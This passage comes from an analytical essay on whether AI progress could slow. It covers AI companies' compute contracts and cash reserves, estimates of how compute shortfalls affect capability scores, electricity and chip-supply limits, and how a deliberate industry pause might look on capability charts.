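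Long contracts add to the delay. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due by September 2027. Anthropic must pay for some of this capacity even if it doesn't use it, so it has little reason to leave chips idle during a short slump.

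Anthropic can also afford the first few years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold its shares. The sale raised that to about $212 billion, three times the first year's bill. OpenAI has a reported $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion this year. If it can spend the full $130 billion, the money will last nearly three years at that rate.

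The same contracts could make a longer slump worse. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year, well above its current revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. If they left, Anthropic would have to cut whatever it could, including research. A contract also guarantees computing power only if the supplier can afford to build the data center.

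Ho and colleagues' results for the LLaMA models give a rough idea of how much a compute shortfall would reduce capability. In those results, ten times the training compute adds an average of about 7.7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a developer planned to triple its compute in a year but 30% of the new capacity never arrived, its compute would grow 2.4-fold and its next model would score about 0.75 points lower than planned. At a rate of 14 points a year, that is less than three weeks of progress. If compute didn't grow at all, the loss would be about 3.7 points, or three months of progress.

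Those figures leave out experiments, so the real loss would be larger. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a company with a third of its planned experimental compute would still improve its algorithms at about 58% of the planned rate. A shortage of money would have to be severe and last for years to turn a slowdown into a plateau.

### Electricity and chips

Compute could also fall short even if money were plentiful. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data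 centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026), so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year.

The IEA says growth is limited by delays in connecting data centers to the grid and by shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step in which manufacturers assemble chips into working units. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

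Computing power can grow much faster than electricity use, because newer chips do more work with the same energy. But a company can't train a model on chips it has no electricity to run. Where the grid is the main limit, a modest fall in investment may reduce computing power very little, because the first projects cancelled could be ones that had no grid connection. The fall might even help the strongest companies by making memory and power equipment cheaper.

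### A deliberate pause

Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. In September 2026, the Nasdaq fell 147 points on a day when investors were reacting to AI executives' calls for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The executives would have had little reason to ask for this if progress had already stalled. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company intends to slow down only if the whole industry does.

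On a chart, a deliberate pause could look the same as an inability to make further progress. If all companies kept to a limit on pretraining loss, as Jakub Pachocki proposes, their loss curves would flatten at that limit, even though each company could have gone further. Public capability scores could also flatten if companies kept improving their models but stopped releasing them.

Companies' use of compute would show whether progress had hit a ceiling or only paused. At a ceiling, they would train with more and more compute and get no better results. During a pause, they would hold back compute they could have used, and capability would start rising again soon after they resumed training.
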